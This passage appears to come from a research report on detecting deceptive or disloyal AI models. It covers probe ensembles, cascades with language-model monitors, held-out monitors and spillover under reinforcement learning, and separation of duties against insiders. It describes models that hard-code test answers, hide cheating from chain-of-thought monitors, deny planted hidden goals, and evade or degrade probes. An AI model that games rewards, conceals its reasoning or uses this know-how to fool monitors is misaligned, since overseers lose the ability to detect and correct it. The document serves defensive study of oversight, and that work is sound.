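With common failure, the second probe provides nearly all of the benefit, raising any-alarm recall from 80% to 88.9%. The next three together add about one percentage point. Twenty probes would still have 90% recall, but their combined false positive rate would be 18%. The correlation between any two probes' misses in this example is only about 0.44, so common failure can dominate even when the probes aren't near copies.

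These figures are for bad cases drawn at random, but an insider may be able to choose a case that every probe misses, just as they might with a single probe. Against insiders, the share of bad cases that all the probes miss therefore matters less than how easily someone could find one.

### How well probes transfer between kinds of deception

Probes are likely to fail together on any kind of deception that none of them has learned to detect. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, studied what determines which kinds a probe detects. They trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B, a small open model from Google. Each training example combined a factual statement with a system prompt (an instruction placed before the conversation) telling the model to be honest or deceptive. The probe learned to tell which prompt the model had received. The researchers left out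 the last five tokens of each statement so that the probe couldn't just learn whether the statement was true.

The experiments varied the wording of the prompts, the set of facts, the tokens the probe read and the layer. Wording explained 70.6% of the variation in the probes' AUROC, compared with 2.7% for the layer, 2.5% for the facts and 0.6% for the tokens. On Llama 3.3 70B, a larger model, wording explained 71.0% and the layer 5.8%. Training the same kind of probe at several layers would therefore produce probes of similar quality, but they might still miss different cases, since two probes can do so even with the same AUROC.

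Natarajan and colleagues also wrote prompts for 16 specific types of deception, such as bluffing and concealment, and tested the resulting probes on ten datasets. A probe with the default prompts had a mean AUROC of 0.689, and the best single probe for all ten datasets reached 0.721. Using the best type-specific probe for each dataset raised the mean to 0.797, but the researchers chose those probes after seeing the results. In a fairer test on synthetic data, where they knew the type of deception in advance, the matching probe beat the default for 12 of the 16 types.

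The researchers suggest combining specialized probes, but many of theirs were less specialized than their names imply. The six probes for evasion, exaggeration, false alarms, forgery, tricks and white lies produced scores with an average correlation of about 0.85. The group that included bluffing, concealment and overt lies had a correlation of 0.53, and the probe for counterfeiting resembled none of the others. A correlation between scores includes cases that both probes get right, so it doesn't directly measure shared misses. But an ensemble of the first six would probably add little to any one of them.

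Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, had reported much better results in 2025. Its linear probes on Llama 3.3 70B distinguished deceptive from honest responses with AUROCs between 0.96 and 0.999. In 2026 an independent researcher reproduced nine of these values exactly from Apollo's released scores, then tried similar probes on five open models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. The researcher trained three probes for each model, one on each of three Apollo datasets covering role-playing, insider trading and sandbagging (deliberately performing badly on a test).

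On unseen examples from the same dataset, the probes' mean AUROC was between 0.88 and 0.91. Across 30 tests on a different dataset, it was 0.468, slightly worse than guessing. Probes trained on role-playing ranked the sandbagging examples backward, with AUROCs from 0.157 to 0.273. Reversing their scores would have raised these to between about 0.73 and 0.84, but knowing to reverse them requires labeled examples of sandbagging. Adding a backward probe to an ensemble can make the ensemble worse, because it pulls the average score in the wrong direction.

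These results don't contradict Apollo's. The models were much smaller and read text that the 70B model had written. The role-playing examples were free dialogue while the sandbagging examples were multiple-choice answers, so a probe could have learned the format instead of the deception. Apollo had also trained its probe differently, on simple facts with instructions to be honest or dishonest. However, when Natarajan and colleagues used Apollo's default prompts on Gemma 2 9B, the AUROC for sandbagging was only 0.518.

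A probe can transfer poorly even when the activations contain the information it needs. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, trained probes for Llama 3.1 8B on the role-playing data and tested them on the other Apollo datasets. They reduced the activations to 100 principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most, and searched for the components that transferred best. Between 8 and 15 components were enough. The AUROC rose from 0.706 to 0.929 on one insider-trading dataset and from 0.606 to 0.832 on sandbagging. Both results are close to what a probe trained directly on those datasets achieved.

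That search used labeled examples from the new dataset, which a developer looking for an unknown secret loyalty wouldn't have. Yoo and Skapars therefore asked a language model to examine the texts that scored highest and lowest on each component and judge whether the contrast between them would apply elsewhere. A probe restricted to the 19 components with the best ratings reached 0.881 on insider trading and 0.662 on sandbagging, closing 78% and 25% of the gap to the best selection. The experiment covered one model and one training dataset.

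The same study found that the components an ordinary probe relied on most transferred poorly. An ensemble may share this weakness, because five teams that train on the same dataset may all rely on its quirks. The choice of layer may also matter more than the 2.7% figure suggests. On the same Llama model and pair of datasets, the independent researcher got an AUROC of 0.157, while Yoo and Skapars started from 0.606. Yoo and Skapars read a layer about halfway through the model, and the independent researcher read one about a quarter of the way through, although other details also differed.

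### More data and more layers

Broader training data appear to help a lot. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained probes on about 153,000 transcripts from 28 varied sources. Half of the transcripts contained a statement that the model had reason to believe was false. They tested the probes on AI agents instructed to pursue a hidden side task while doing an ordinary job. After each step, they inserted a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and compared the probe's scores for the answers "yes" and "no".

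Their best probe had an AUROC of 0.987 on one set of agent tasks, compared with 0.977 for the strongest language model that read only the agent's actions. The difference was larger at a strict threshold. With a 1% false positive rate, one probe flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the bad steps than a language model did for agents running on the 397-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5, a Chinese open model. Accuracy was still rising when the researchers ran out of training data, so the poor transfer in the smaller experiments may be largely due to narrow training sets.

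All of these probes read six layers, spaced between 30% and 90% of the way through the model. The two simpler designs fit a separate classifier to each layer and averaged the six scores. Two joint designs read the layers together, so they could learn that a value at one layer matters only in combination with a value at another. On Kimi K3, another large Chinese model, averaging linear probes gave an AUROC of 0.89 and averaging small neural networks gave 0.94, while both joint designs reached 0.98. On the other large models, the AUROCs of all four designs were within 0.05 of one another.

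The joint probes' advantage on Kimi K3 may not come from the layers alone. These probes also read many tokens, while the averaged probes read only one. One joint design had about 8 million adjustable parameters, compared with 43,000 for the averaged linear probes.

Anthropic got cleaner evidence about layers from a simpler probe. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) joined the activations from every layer of Claude Sonnet 4 into one list and fit a linear probe to it. In a test on about 7,000 exchanges from people trying to obtain information about chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, about 1.4% of attacks succeeded. The rate was higher whenever the probe read fewer layers.

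Reading many layers can make a probe more accurate, but it is still one detector with one training set and one file of weights. An insider who can read activations at one layer can usually read them at all the others, so building a copy of a multi-layer probe takes more computing but no additional access. An insider who mislabels the training data also affects every layer.

### Pairing probes with language models

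A design choice can make different probes fail in the same way, as Google's work on Gemini shows. Kramár and colleagues tested probes on inputs that were typically close to a million tokens long, with a harmful request placed somewhere among harmless computer code. A linear probe that averaged its scores over all tokens missed 99% of these attacks, and an attention probe, which learns to give some tokens more weight, missed 88%. Combining the two would have helped little, because the harmless text obscured the signal in both.

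A probe that took weighted averages over windows of ten tokens and kept the highest average missed only 3% of the long attacks. Another probe, which relied on the individual highest-scoring tokens, caught every long attack but flagged 82% of harmless long inputs. Training an attention probe directly on long inputs also worked, but required 22 times the training resources.

The window probe and a prompted language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, had different strengths. The probe missed fewer long attacks (3% vs. 6%) and fewer attacks that used publicly known methods (2% vs. 9%). Flash missed fewer harmful conversations that developed over several turns (14% vs. 26%) and fewer attacks that another AI model had rewritten (21% vs. 42%).

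A cascade of the two detectors took advantage of these differences. When the probe passed 8% of cases to Flash, the overall error was lower than for either detector alone. Kramár and colleagues also found that a cascade could beat Flash at about a fiftieth of its cost. The cost saving is more certain than the accuracy gain, because the error bars for most versions overlapped.

Anthropic reached similar conclusions in earlier work on monitors that need little computation. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues trained detectors on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them seeking information about biological weapons. A linear probe performed about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the size of the main model, and added almost no computation. Using a probe as the first stage of a cascade reduced computation more than tenfold without a significant loss of performance.

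Some of these cascades were slightly more accurate than the strong classifier alone, even though the weaker first-stage probe only removes cases from consideration. The researchers attribute this to uncorrelated errors between the two detectors. Suppose the strong classifier would flag 90 bad cases and 10 harmless ones. If the probe clears one of the 90 and five of the 10, the cascade loses one detection but halves the false alarms. The researchers caution that this advantage may disappear against someone who deliberately targets the probe.

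*Constitutional Classifiers++* directly tests whether a probe adds something that another text classifier wouldn't. Averaging the scores of the all-layer probe and a small text classifier stopped more attacks than averaging the scores of two text classifiers. The probe's scores were also less correlated with the small classifier's than the two text classifiers' scores were with each other. The detectors had similar training data, so the difference probably came from reading activations instead of text. The researchers chose the weights for each average using the test data, which may exaggerate the gains. However, equal weights worked almost as well for the probe and the small classifier.

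The final system uses both averaging and a cascade. A probe reads every exchange with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and passes on those with high scores, about 5.5% of traffic. A text classifier then scores these, and the system calculates

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

In a month-long trial on real traffic, the system flagged 0.05% of requests and used about a fortieth of the compute needed to run Anthropic's earlier classifier on every request. Testers spent roughly 1,700 hours trying to defeat it and found one serious weakness.

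Google and Anthropic designed these systems to stop outside users from misusing a model, not to stop insiders. Their testers couldn't edit a threshold, relabel training data or delete an alert. The experiments are good evidence that probes and language models can make different mistakes, and that combining them takes an acceptable amount of compute. But they provide little evidence about how the combination would perform against someone who could study both parts.

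### When different detectors still fail together

In *Decorrelation Is Not Complementarity*, Jha (2026) tested whether using detectors from different suppliers helps avoid shared mistakes. Each of 24 open models from nine families read computer programs and judged whether they contained a backdoor. When models had similar skill, pairs from different families performed no better than pairs from the same family. Panels of models selected for low correlation didn't beat the best single model on new data.

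Jha explains this by dividing agreement into two parts. Two monitors may give similar scores because both recognize the real backdoors, or because they make the same errors. Skilled monitors agree mainly for the first reason, while weak monitors often disagree because each is wrong about different programs. The two parts correlated in opposite directions with the gain from combining two monitors (rank correlations of −0.25 and +0.26), so total agreement barely predicted that gain (+0.05). A developer who chose the least correlated probes could end up with the least accurate ones.

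Ensembles can still be worthwhile when no strong detector is available. Koran and colleagues, whose data Jha used, found that 94.6% of varied five-monitor ensembles beat one call to a stronger model at about the same cost. In Jha's experiments, the benefit shrank as the monitors became more skilled. Both studies used monitors that read text, and nobody has shown that the same pattern holds for probes.

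*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) shows that language models often choose the same wrong answer, especially when they are accurate or closely related. Two models from different companies, with no publicly known connection, gave the same answer to more than 99.8% of the questions that both got wrong. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model chose the right answer, but the models that were wrong usually chose the same wrong option and outvoted those that were right.

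Raising an alarm whenever any detector does would avoid that problem, but it would also let through every false alarm from a single detector. This rule helps only if at least one detector can recognize the bad case, and sometimes none can. The UK AI Security Institute's *Why we're working on white box control* describes tests in which probes detected sandbagging very well in a small model on simple tasks, while a monitor that read the model's output did poorly. Both kinds of monitor became less accurate with a larger model, and again with a harder coding task. On the harder task, the model made more unintentional mistakes, which the probe had difficulty distinguishing from deliberate ones.

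An experiment by Hollinsworth and colleagues is closer to the problem of secret loyalties. They trained a model to steer customers toward a fictional cloud provider, Bird Labs, and to deny having this goal. The model steered customers only when its instructions said the user was an enterprise customer. In that condition, a probe distinguished the false denials from honest ones with an AUROC of 0.997. When the instructions said the user was on the free tier, the model behaved normally. The AUROC for its denials fell to 0.75, and the probe flagged only 2% of them at a 2% false positive rate.

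The researchers suggest that the model may not "believe" it has the goal in the second condition. If so, its denial isn't a lie, and a probe for lies has nothing to detect. Adding more probes of the same kind wouldn't help, because they would all depend on the enterprise condition being active, and an insider could defeat them all by keeping that condition out of an audit.

### Combining varied features with random choice

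A developer might also give each detector different information and randomly choose which detectors to use. *Robust Ensemble of Selectively Strengthened and Augmented Predictors* (Memarzadehsaghezi, Madani and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a method called RESSAP. It ranks input features by how much a classifier relies on them, by how little its accuracy changes when they contain noise, and by both measures combined. It then trains a group of classifiers on different selections of the top-ranked features, with random noise added to the training data. For each new case, it chooses about a third of the classifiers at random and adds up their predicted probabilities.

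The test data were 600 artificial points with ten features each, and the attackers could only submit inputs and see the resulting labels. They succeeded every time against a single standard classifier and 32.5% of the time against RESSAP. Accuracy on ordinary data rose slightly, from 94.2% to 96.5%. The researchers then removed one part of the method at a time:

| Version | Attack success | Ordinary accuracy |
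|---|---|---|
| Single classifier | 100% | 94.2% |
| Full RESSAP | 32.5% | 96.5% |
| Without random choice of classifiers | 35.6% | 96.5% |
| Without added noise | 36.8% | 97.2% |
| Without feature selection | 51.5% | 91.7% |

Random choice made a difference of only three percentage points, compared with 19 for feature selection. This fits the results of Lucas and colleagues on image classifiers. For a developer with limited time, finding probes that depend on different information seems more valuable than choosing randomly among similar ones.

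The feature selections could correspond to different layers or groups of principal components in a language model, but the benefit might be smaller. RESSAP's artificial features varied independently, so a classifier without one of them lacked that information. A language model may spread the same signal across thousands of activation values, so two probes using separate halves of those values could still classify inputs almost identically. RESSAP's classifiers also overlap, since those built from the same ranking all share its top feature.

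When running every probe takes little compute, running a random subset can miss acts that the full set would catch. Suppose a developer has ten probes with an any-alarm rule, and an act would trigger two of them. Running all ten is certain to catch it, while running three at random catches it with probability 1 − (8 × 7 × 6)/(10 × 9 × 8), or 53%. Running only three makes sense only if running all ten would raise too many false alarms or let insiders learn too much about the probes from their verdicts.

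### What would count as real diversity

The most useful measure of a new detector is how many bad cases it catches that all the others miss, with the combined false positive rate held constant. The developer should also report the share of bad cases that every detector misses. Even if an ensemble catches all of n independent bad cases, this share could be as high as about 3/n at 95% confidence. Supporting a claim that the share is at most 0.032% would take more than 9,000 varied bad cases, and the claim would apply only to acts that resemble those cases.

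The results of Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the probes' training data should differ in the kind of deception, not just the topic. It also helps to vary the format, with one probe trained on dialogue and another on an agent's actions, so that they don't all mistake the same writing style for deception.

Combining probes from different layers provides less diversity than combining a probe with other detectors. In most language models, each layer adds its output to what it receives from the previous layer, so neighboring layers contain much of the same information. Probes on distant layers are more likely to miss different cases, but confirming this requires comparing their misses. It may be better to use one probe that reads all the layers for accuracy and other detectors for diversity.

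Adding other kinds of detectors can cover failures that all probes share. A language model can check an agent's actions even if its activations look normal. Probes and the language model may both miss a secret loyalty whose trigger is absent, but a search of the training data like the one by Lamerton and Roger could find it, because the poisoned examples are there whether or not the trigger is active.

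Having different people build each detector matters because people's assumptions enter a detector through its labels. Anthropic trained its all-layer probe on labels from another classifier, so the probe could also miss any type of harm that the classifier consistently missed. An insider who writes the labeling instructions for every detector could create such a gap deliberately by defining one kind of loyalty as acceptable behavior. Separate builders would have to write their own definitions and collect their own examples, because separately written code trained on the same labels would learn the same exception.

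## Experiments on monitors kept out of training

A developer who has a monitor that recognizes cheating or deception can penalize the model in training whenever the monitor flags it. The model may then behave better, or it may learn to behave just as badly in ways the monitor is less likely to flag. To tell which happened, developers usually check the finished model with a held-out monitor, one that played no part in training. This check is reliable only if training against one monitor doesn't make the others less accurate, and recent experiments show that it sometimes does.

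### Why a training signal can stop working

Reinforcement learning adjusts a model to earn more reward. To discourage cheating, a developer can subtract a penalty based on a monitor's score:

reward = R − λP

Here R is 1 if the model's work passes a test and 0 if it fails, P is the monitor's suspicion score from 0 to 1, and λ sets the size of the penalty.

Suppose that honest attempts pass 60% of the time and arouse no suspicion, so their average reward is 0.6. Cheating always passes and gets a reward of 1 − λP, where P is the suspicion score. With λ at 1, cheating gets more reward than honesty whenever its suspicion score is below 0.4. An obvious cheat that scores 0.95 gets a reward of only 0.05, while one that scores 0.2 gets 0.8. The formula doesn't depend on whether the model actually cheated, so training can favor cheating that arouses little suspicion as easily as honesty.

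### Spillover in written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and a second language model can monitor it. OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* found that adding such a monitor to the reward could make agents more capable and better aligned when the training pressure was light. But the paper also found that this training can lead agents to write reasoning in which the monitor no longer detects bad behavior. It therefore proposed penalizing only the final output and keeping the reasoning monitor out of training.

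*Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* shows two ways that keeping a chain-of-thought monitor out of training can fail. A model that learns to produce safe-looking outputs may generalize to producing safe-looking reasoning. Also, because each token depends on the ones before it, safe-looking reasoning tends to lead to safe-looking output, so rewarding the output reinforces that reasoning.

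The researchers call this feedback spillover, meaning that training against one monitor weakens another. Their summary, *Output supervision can obfuscate the CoT*, reports strong spillover in every environment they tested. Whenever the output monitor's suspicion score fell and the task reward rose, the reasoning monitor's suspicion score fell too. Two countermeasures looked promising in two environments but hurt the model's performance in a third.

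Developers can also expose the reasoning to training by mistake. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes how Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to a model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The training run was small and wasn't part of any production model. Terms related to cheating became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features of the solutions associated with cheating increased by 26%. The share of cheats that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run that didn't expose the reasoning to training, the model mentioned cheating at a roughly constant rate.

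If the number of cheats also rose by 26%, every 100 cheats at the start would become 126 by the end, and the number the model didn't mention would rise from 11 to 46. Someone who looked only at how often the model wrote about cheating would have concluded that the model was improving.

A similar accident at OpenAI appears to have done less damage. Some of OpenAI's graders had access to models' reasoning during training, but OpenAI's measure of how easily the reasoning could be monitored stayed fairly constant. OpenAI repeated the training for one affected model, GPT-5.4 Instant, and found no effect on this measure, but it did not repeat the training for GPT-5.4 Thinking. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* considers this moderately strong evidence against serious damage, because it rules out a very large effect but not a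 subtle one. Access to the reasoning also had no easily measured effect on the grades, so the model may have had little incentive to change what it wrote, whereas Google's penalty targeted shortcuts directly.

Ordinary reinforcement learning seems to harm monitorability less than either accident might suggest. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* found no meaningful loss at the training scales then in use. Like the two accidents, that study concerns text, so it doesn't show whether a probe would have recognized the cheats that Google's model left unmentioned. A separate experiment on open models gives some reason to think a probe might have, because linear probes kept high recall even after training had taught a model to mislead a monitor of its reasoning.

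### Evaded and degraded monitors

A monitor can fail during training in two ways. It has been evaded if bad cases score lower than before, so that many fall below the old threshold. It has been degraded if bad and harmless cases have become harder to tell apart. A new threshold can fix a monitor that has been evaded but not degraded.

The sensitivity index, written d′ and pronounced "d prime", measures how well a monitor separates the two groups. It is the distance between their average scores in standard deviations:

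d′ = (μ_bad − μ_harmless)/σ

where μ is a group's average score and σ is the typical spread of scores within a group. If both groups follow bell curves, d′ determines the AUROC:

AUROC = Φ(d′/√2)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. A d′ of 0 gives an AUROC of 0.5, a d′ of 1 gives 0.76, and a d′ of 4 gives 0.998.

The table shows a made-up monitor before training and after three kinds of change. Scores in each group have a standard deviation of 1, and the old threshold is 2. The last column gives the recall after the developer resets the threshold to restore the original false positive rate of about 2%.

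| State of the monitor | Harmless average | Bad average | d′ | Recall, old threshold | False positive rate, old threshold | Recall, new threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | 4 | 4 | 98% | 2% | 98% |
| Evaded only | −3 | 1 | 4 | 16% | Almost zero | 98% |
| Degraded only | 3 | 4 | 1 | 98% | 84% | 16% |
| Evaded and degraded | 0 | 1 | 1 | 16% | 2% | 16% |

The failure in the last row is the hardest to notice in operation because the false positive rate is the same as before training. The review team's workload looks normal while the monitor misses 84% of bad cases.

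### The Aether Research experiment

In July 2026 the AI safety group Aether Research published a direct test of spillover between text monitors and probes. The group trained Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on short programming problems that were easy to cheat on. The reward depended only on whether the code passed a public test, so the model could earn it by writing the expected answer into the code instead of solving the problem. Runs in which the model stayed honest passed about 60% of the time at best, so it had a strong incentive to cheat.

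The researchers added a length penalty to the reward formula above. They set λ to 1 in many runs, and in others they set it to 0.5 or raised it gradually from 0 to 1.

Two language models served as text monitors, rating how suspicious each answer was from 0 to 10. Anthropic's Haiku 3 was the weaker monitor, with an AUROC of 0.90 on example cheats, and DeepSeek-chat was the stronger, with 0.99. Each had a version that read only the output and another that also read the reasoning. The researchers also trained two linear probes, one on human-written honest solutions and cheats for the same problems. In each run, they penalized the model with one monitor and measured how all the monitors changed. Control runs had no monitor penalty.

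The researchers ran text from the model in training through a frozen copy of the original model and applied the probes only to the copy's activations. Any loss of accuracy therefore came from changes in what the model wrote. The study doesn't test whether training also changed the model's internal representations, which could weaken a probe on the trained model itself even if the text stayed the same.

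The stronger text monitor was very difficult to evade. A model that learned to evade one version of the weaker monitor usually evaded the other too. Training against text monitors also helped the model evade the probes slightly. Training against probes seemed to help it evade text monitors less often, though the error bars for this were large.

Degradation followed a different pattern. Most monitors got slightly worse even in the control runs, probably because the model cheated more as training went on, so the researchers subtracted that loss. After this correction, training against the stronger text monitor made most other monitors better at separating cheats from honest code, while training against the weaker one degraded the probes. Training against a probe degraded all the text monitors quite strongly, perhaps more than it degraded the other probe.

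Evasion seemed to spread between monitors more readily than degradation did, though the researchers were unsure how seriously to take this result. If it holds more widely, a held-out monitor will need a new threshold more often than a replacement. The researchers also estimated what would happen if training did fool the stronger monitor, and found that each drop in its suspicion score came with at least as large a drop in the weaker monitor's. But most of the cheats behind this estimate had lowered the stronger monitor's score only from about 1.0 to 0.9, so the estimate is weak evidence about what happens when a monitor fails completely.

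In one run, the researchers trained the model against the weaker monitor that read both reasoning and output. The d′ of the stronger monitor of the same type, which was kept out of training, fell from 3.75 to 1.25, or from 0.996 to 0.810 in AUROC. If its scores followed normal distributions, its recall at a 1% false positive rate would have fallen from about 92% to 14%. The weaker monitors and both probes ended with a d′ of zero.

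These monitors failed for different reasons. The weaker text monitors began to rate cheats as harmless. The stronger ones still rated cheats as suspicious, but they also began to rate honest code as suspicious, because the model now surrounded correct solutions with the same odd language it used for cheats. The probes rated everything as suspicious. A developer who checked only whether a held-out monitor still gave known cheats high scores would have missed the damage to the stronger monitors and the probes.

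The researchers caution against relying on any single figure. They used one model and one environment, ran only a few dozen training runs, and restricted their main comparisons to runs in which the model cheated more than 10% of the time at some point. They couldn't explain why a monitor used in training sometimes degraded less than one held out of it, and couldn't have predicted beforehand whether spillover between probes and text monitors would help or harm the held-out monitor. They advise relying on a held-out monitor only with evidence or a theoretical reason to believe it will survive the particular kind of training being used.

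### When the activations change too

A probe on a live model can also fail because the activations have changed. *The Obfuscation Atlas* (2026), from the safety research organization FAR.AI, introduced the programming task that Aether used and measured the results of training against deception probes. Some models continued to cheat without triggering the probe, while others became honest when the probe penalty was large enough and a second constraint kept the model close to its starting point. Activations also drifted enough to weaken probes in runs with no probe penalty, so keeping a probe out of training doesn't guarantee that it stays accurate.

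How a developer uses the probe in training probably matters. In the indirect method, the probe only scores finished answers. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) uses probe scores, instead of the usual text classifier, to decide which of two answers the model should prefer. In the direct method, training calculates how each activation affects the probe's score and adjusts the model accordingly. For a linear probe, s = w · h + b, the derivative of the score with respect to the activation h is w. Training can therefore lower the score by moving activations in the direction opposite to w, whether or not the model's behavior improves.

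*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) measured how the probe's direction changes during training. One version kept the probe frozen, a second updated it continuously, and a third replaced it with a newly fitted probe after each update. Training shifted the model's activations across the frozen probe's fixed boundary, so they evaded detection. The updated and refitted probes rotated by up to about 90 degrees from where they started, the angle at which the old and new directions have no overlap.

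Refitting a probe on fresh examples alone may barely change its direction, but training the model against the probe first can change it completely. An insider's old copy would then be a poor guide to the new probe. This advantage is only temporary against anyone who can read the new activations and fit another copy.

Probes with different weights can still give the same scores, however. The toxicity study trained each probe on 500 examples from a separate part of the data, and the probes' weights had little in common. But suppose two numbers in an activation are always equal. Probes with weights (1, 0) and (0, 1) on those numbers point in perpendicular directions, yet they give every case the same score. Training that lowered one score would lower the other by the same amount. To find out whether a probe is really held out, a developer has to measure how its scores change when the model trains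 against something else.

### The dispute over training on internals

Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, argues in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* that researchers should study how to train on a model's internals. He disagrees with the many AI safety researchers who think developers should never do this, but takes no position on whether frontier developers should adopt such methods. He argues that all training relies on imperfect stand-ins for good behavior, and he sees no fundamental reason why activations should be off limits when outputs are not. He also thinks some goals may be easier to specify using internals, which could show whether a model behaved well only because it knew someone was watching.

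Nanda adds that training tends to take the easiest route to a reward. If honesty is nearly as rewarding as cheating, a small penalty on cheating is enough to make honesty more rewarding. Under the reward formula with λ set to 1, when honest attempts pass 60% of the time, cheating earns more than honesty only if its suspicion score is below 0.4. When honest attempts pass 95% of the time, the score has to be below 0.05. A probe is therefore safer as a training signal on tasks that the model can already do honestly.

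Critics who replied to the essay want to keep at least one detector out of training. If developers train on outputs, they can still check the reasoning, and if the reasoning becomes unreliable, they can check the activations. If they train on the activations and the bad behavior seems to disappear, the model may have learned to hide it there too, and they have nothing left to check. One critic also expects companies to adopt any useful technique unless someone has already shown that it hides bad behavior, which puts the burden of proof on the wrong side.

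Nanda replies that internals are a broad category, so other tools might still work after linear probes fail. He also doubts that the test set the critics want to protect is very useful yet, since he doesn't trust any existing lie detector. This argument seems weaker for secret loyalties. *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2026), by FAR.AI's deception team, describes a model trained to use the word "incidentally" in every answer about physics and to deny the goal unless given a password. Questioning such a model reveals little, so a developer may need the activations for the final check even if current probes are unreliable.

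FAR.AI's team also argues that probes should be harder to defeat than text monitors in typical reinforcement learning. Models rely on their internal representations for useful work, so suppressing those representations tends to make the models less capable, and ordinary training puts less pressure on activations than on outputs. In one run of the Aether experiment, however, changes in the text alone made both probes useless.

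The two sides also disagree about which uses of a probe are most dangerous. Nanda worries most about retraining the probe every hundred steps or so during training against it, because this pushes the model toward representations that no probe can read. He expects that a new probe would probably work after training against a frozen one. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* is more optimistic, presenting probe updates as compatible with later monitoring. One critic suspects that using probe scores only as a reward is worse than training against the probe directly, because the model may learn to avoid many probes rather than one. Nanda thinks using the scores only as a reward is less concerning. Experiments could settle both questions by fitting new probes after each kind of training and comparing their AUROCs.

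### Secret probes and spillover

Secrecy protects a held-out probe from people who might study it, but ordinary training can still weaken the probe by changing the model. This spillover can happen even if nobody on the training team knows the probe exists, and access logs would not reveal it because no one would have gained access. Withholding the probe from the training team is still worthwhile, but the developer also has to measure whether the probe works on each new version of the model.

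An insider who chooses the training signals could damage a held-out monitor without modifying it. In the Aether experiment, including a weak text monitor in the reward degraded the probes, while including a strong one improved most of the other monitors. Picking the weaker, cheaper monitor would look like an ordinary budget decision. People outside the training team should therefore review which monitors contribute to the reward and compare the held-out monitor's performance against a control run.

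The accidents at Google and OpenAI show that the barrier between monitoring and training can fail unintentionally. A deliberate breach could look much like an accident. A held-out monitor can also influence training indirectly, for example if someone uses its scores to filter the training data or choose between two versions of the model.

### How often to use a held-out monitor

Checking only at the end of training is risky because the monitor may no longer be able to detect a problem by then. In Aether's experiments, monitors usually degraded over time, so a few checks during a run had a better chance of revealing the degradation early. But each check also gives the team information it can use to change the model, and with enough checks the monitor effectively becomes a training signal.

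Choosing among many versions has the same effect. Suppose a team has 100 equally bad versions of a model whose held-out scores differ only by random noise. If the team releases the version with the lowest score, that score will typically be about 2.5 standard deviations below the average, so the model will look better than the others even though it is just as bad.

Repeated attempts can defeat a simple pass-or-fail check, just as they can defeat a randomized classifier. If an insider has poisoned the training data, every new run may produce a disloyal model. Even a monitor that catches each one with 80% probability has about an 89% chance of passing at least one in ten runs, if its misses are independent. After a failed check, developers should therefore investigate the data and training process before starting another run. They should also report the number of failed runs alongside the final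 pass.

A developer could reduce these risks by dividing the work between two held-out monitors. The first would run at a few fixed points during training, and its results could be used only to stop the run. The second would run once on the finished model, and the developer would not rely on it again if the team changed the model in response. This arrangement depends on the second monitor still working after the model is trained against other signals, so the developer would need to test that first on models it doesn't plan to release.

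### When to recalibrate or retrain

Resetting a threshold requires only harmless cases, which are plentiful. In the table's second row, harmless scores average −3 after training, so a developer who wants a 2% false positive rate would move the threshold from 2 to −1, and recall would return to 98%. In the third row, the same procedure would bring the false positive rate back to 2% but reduce recall to 16%. Developers should therefore always check d′ separately when they recalibrate.

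That check needs bad cases produced by the new model, with labels that don't come from the monitor. Aether could examine the code to determine whether a program cheated. Nobody has comparable labels for an unknown secret loyalty, so a developer would have to rely on canary tests or on copies of the new model with planted test loyalties. Small test sets can also miss gradual damage. With 50 bad cases and 50 harmless ones, a measured AUROC of 0.81 has a 95% margin of error of about 0.09.

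If d′ has fallen, the developer needs to find out why before fitting a new probe. The developer can run the new model's text through both the new model and a frozen copy of the old one. If the old probe still works on the frozen copy but fails on the new model, the activations have changed, and a new probe may restore accuracy. If it fails on both, the text has changed, and the new probe will need examples of the new behavior. In either case, continuing to train the model against the new probe would make that probe another training signal.

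## Security practice on dividing duties between training and monitoring teams

A held-out monitor stays out of training only if the people who train the model can't use it, and a probe stays secret only if few people can read its weights. Both conditions depend on how a company divides access among its staff. Government agencies, banks and spacecraft operators have worked on this problem for decades, and AI developers can use their rules.

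### Four rules from security standards

NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* is a catalog of safeguards written for US federal agencies and widely used by other organizations. Its rule on separation of duties aims to stop one person from doing harm without accomplices. For example, staff who control access to a system shouldn't also manage its audit records, because they could give themselves access and then delete the evidence. Organizations should look for such combinations across all their systems, because an engineer's permissions in the training system and in the alert system may each look harmless but be dangerous together.

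Least privilege means that people and programs get only the access their tasks require. NIST counts the settings of intrusion detectors and filters as sensitive information, and a probe's threshold is the same kind of setting. NIST also says that ordinary users should not be able to disable or circumvent defenses like these detectors and filters, and that organizations should log each use of special privileges and regularly review whether people still need them. Least privilege covers software that acts on a user's behalf, so it would apply to AI agents.

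Two-person approval, or dual authorization, requires two authorized people to agree before an action goes ahead. *CM-5 Access Restrictions for Change*, the catalog's entry on system changes, adds that both people need the skills to judge whether a change is correct and are accountable for it. *AU-9 Protection of Audit Information* applies the same rule to moving or deleting audit records. NIST suggests rotating these duties to make collusion harder. It also tells organizations to consider the danger of waiting for a second approval when public safety depends on an immediate response.

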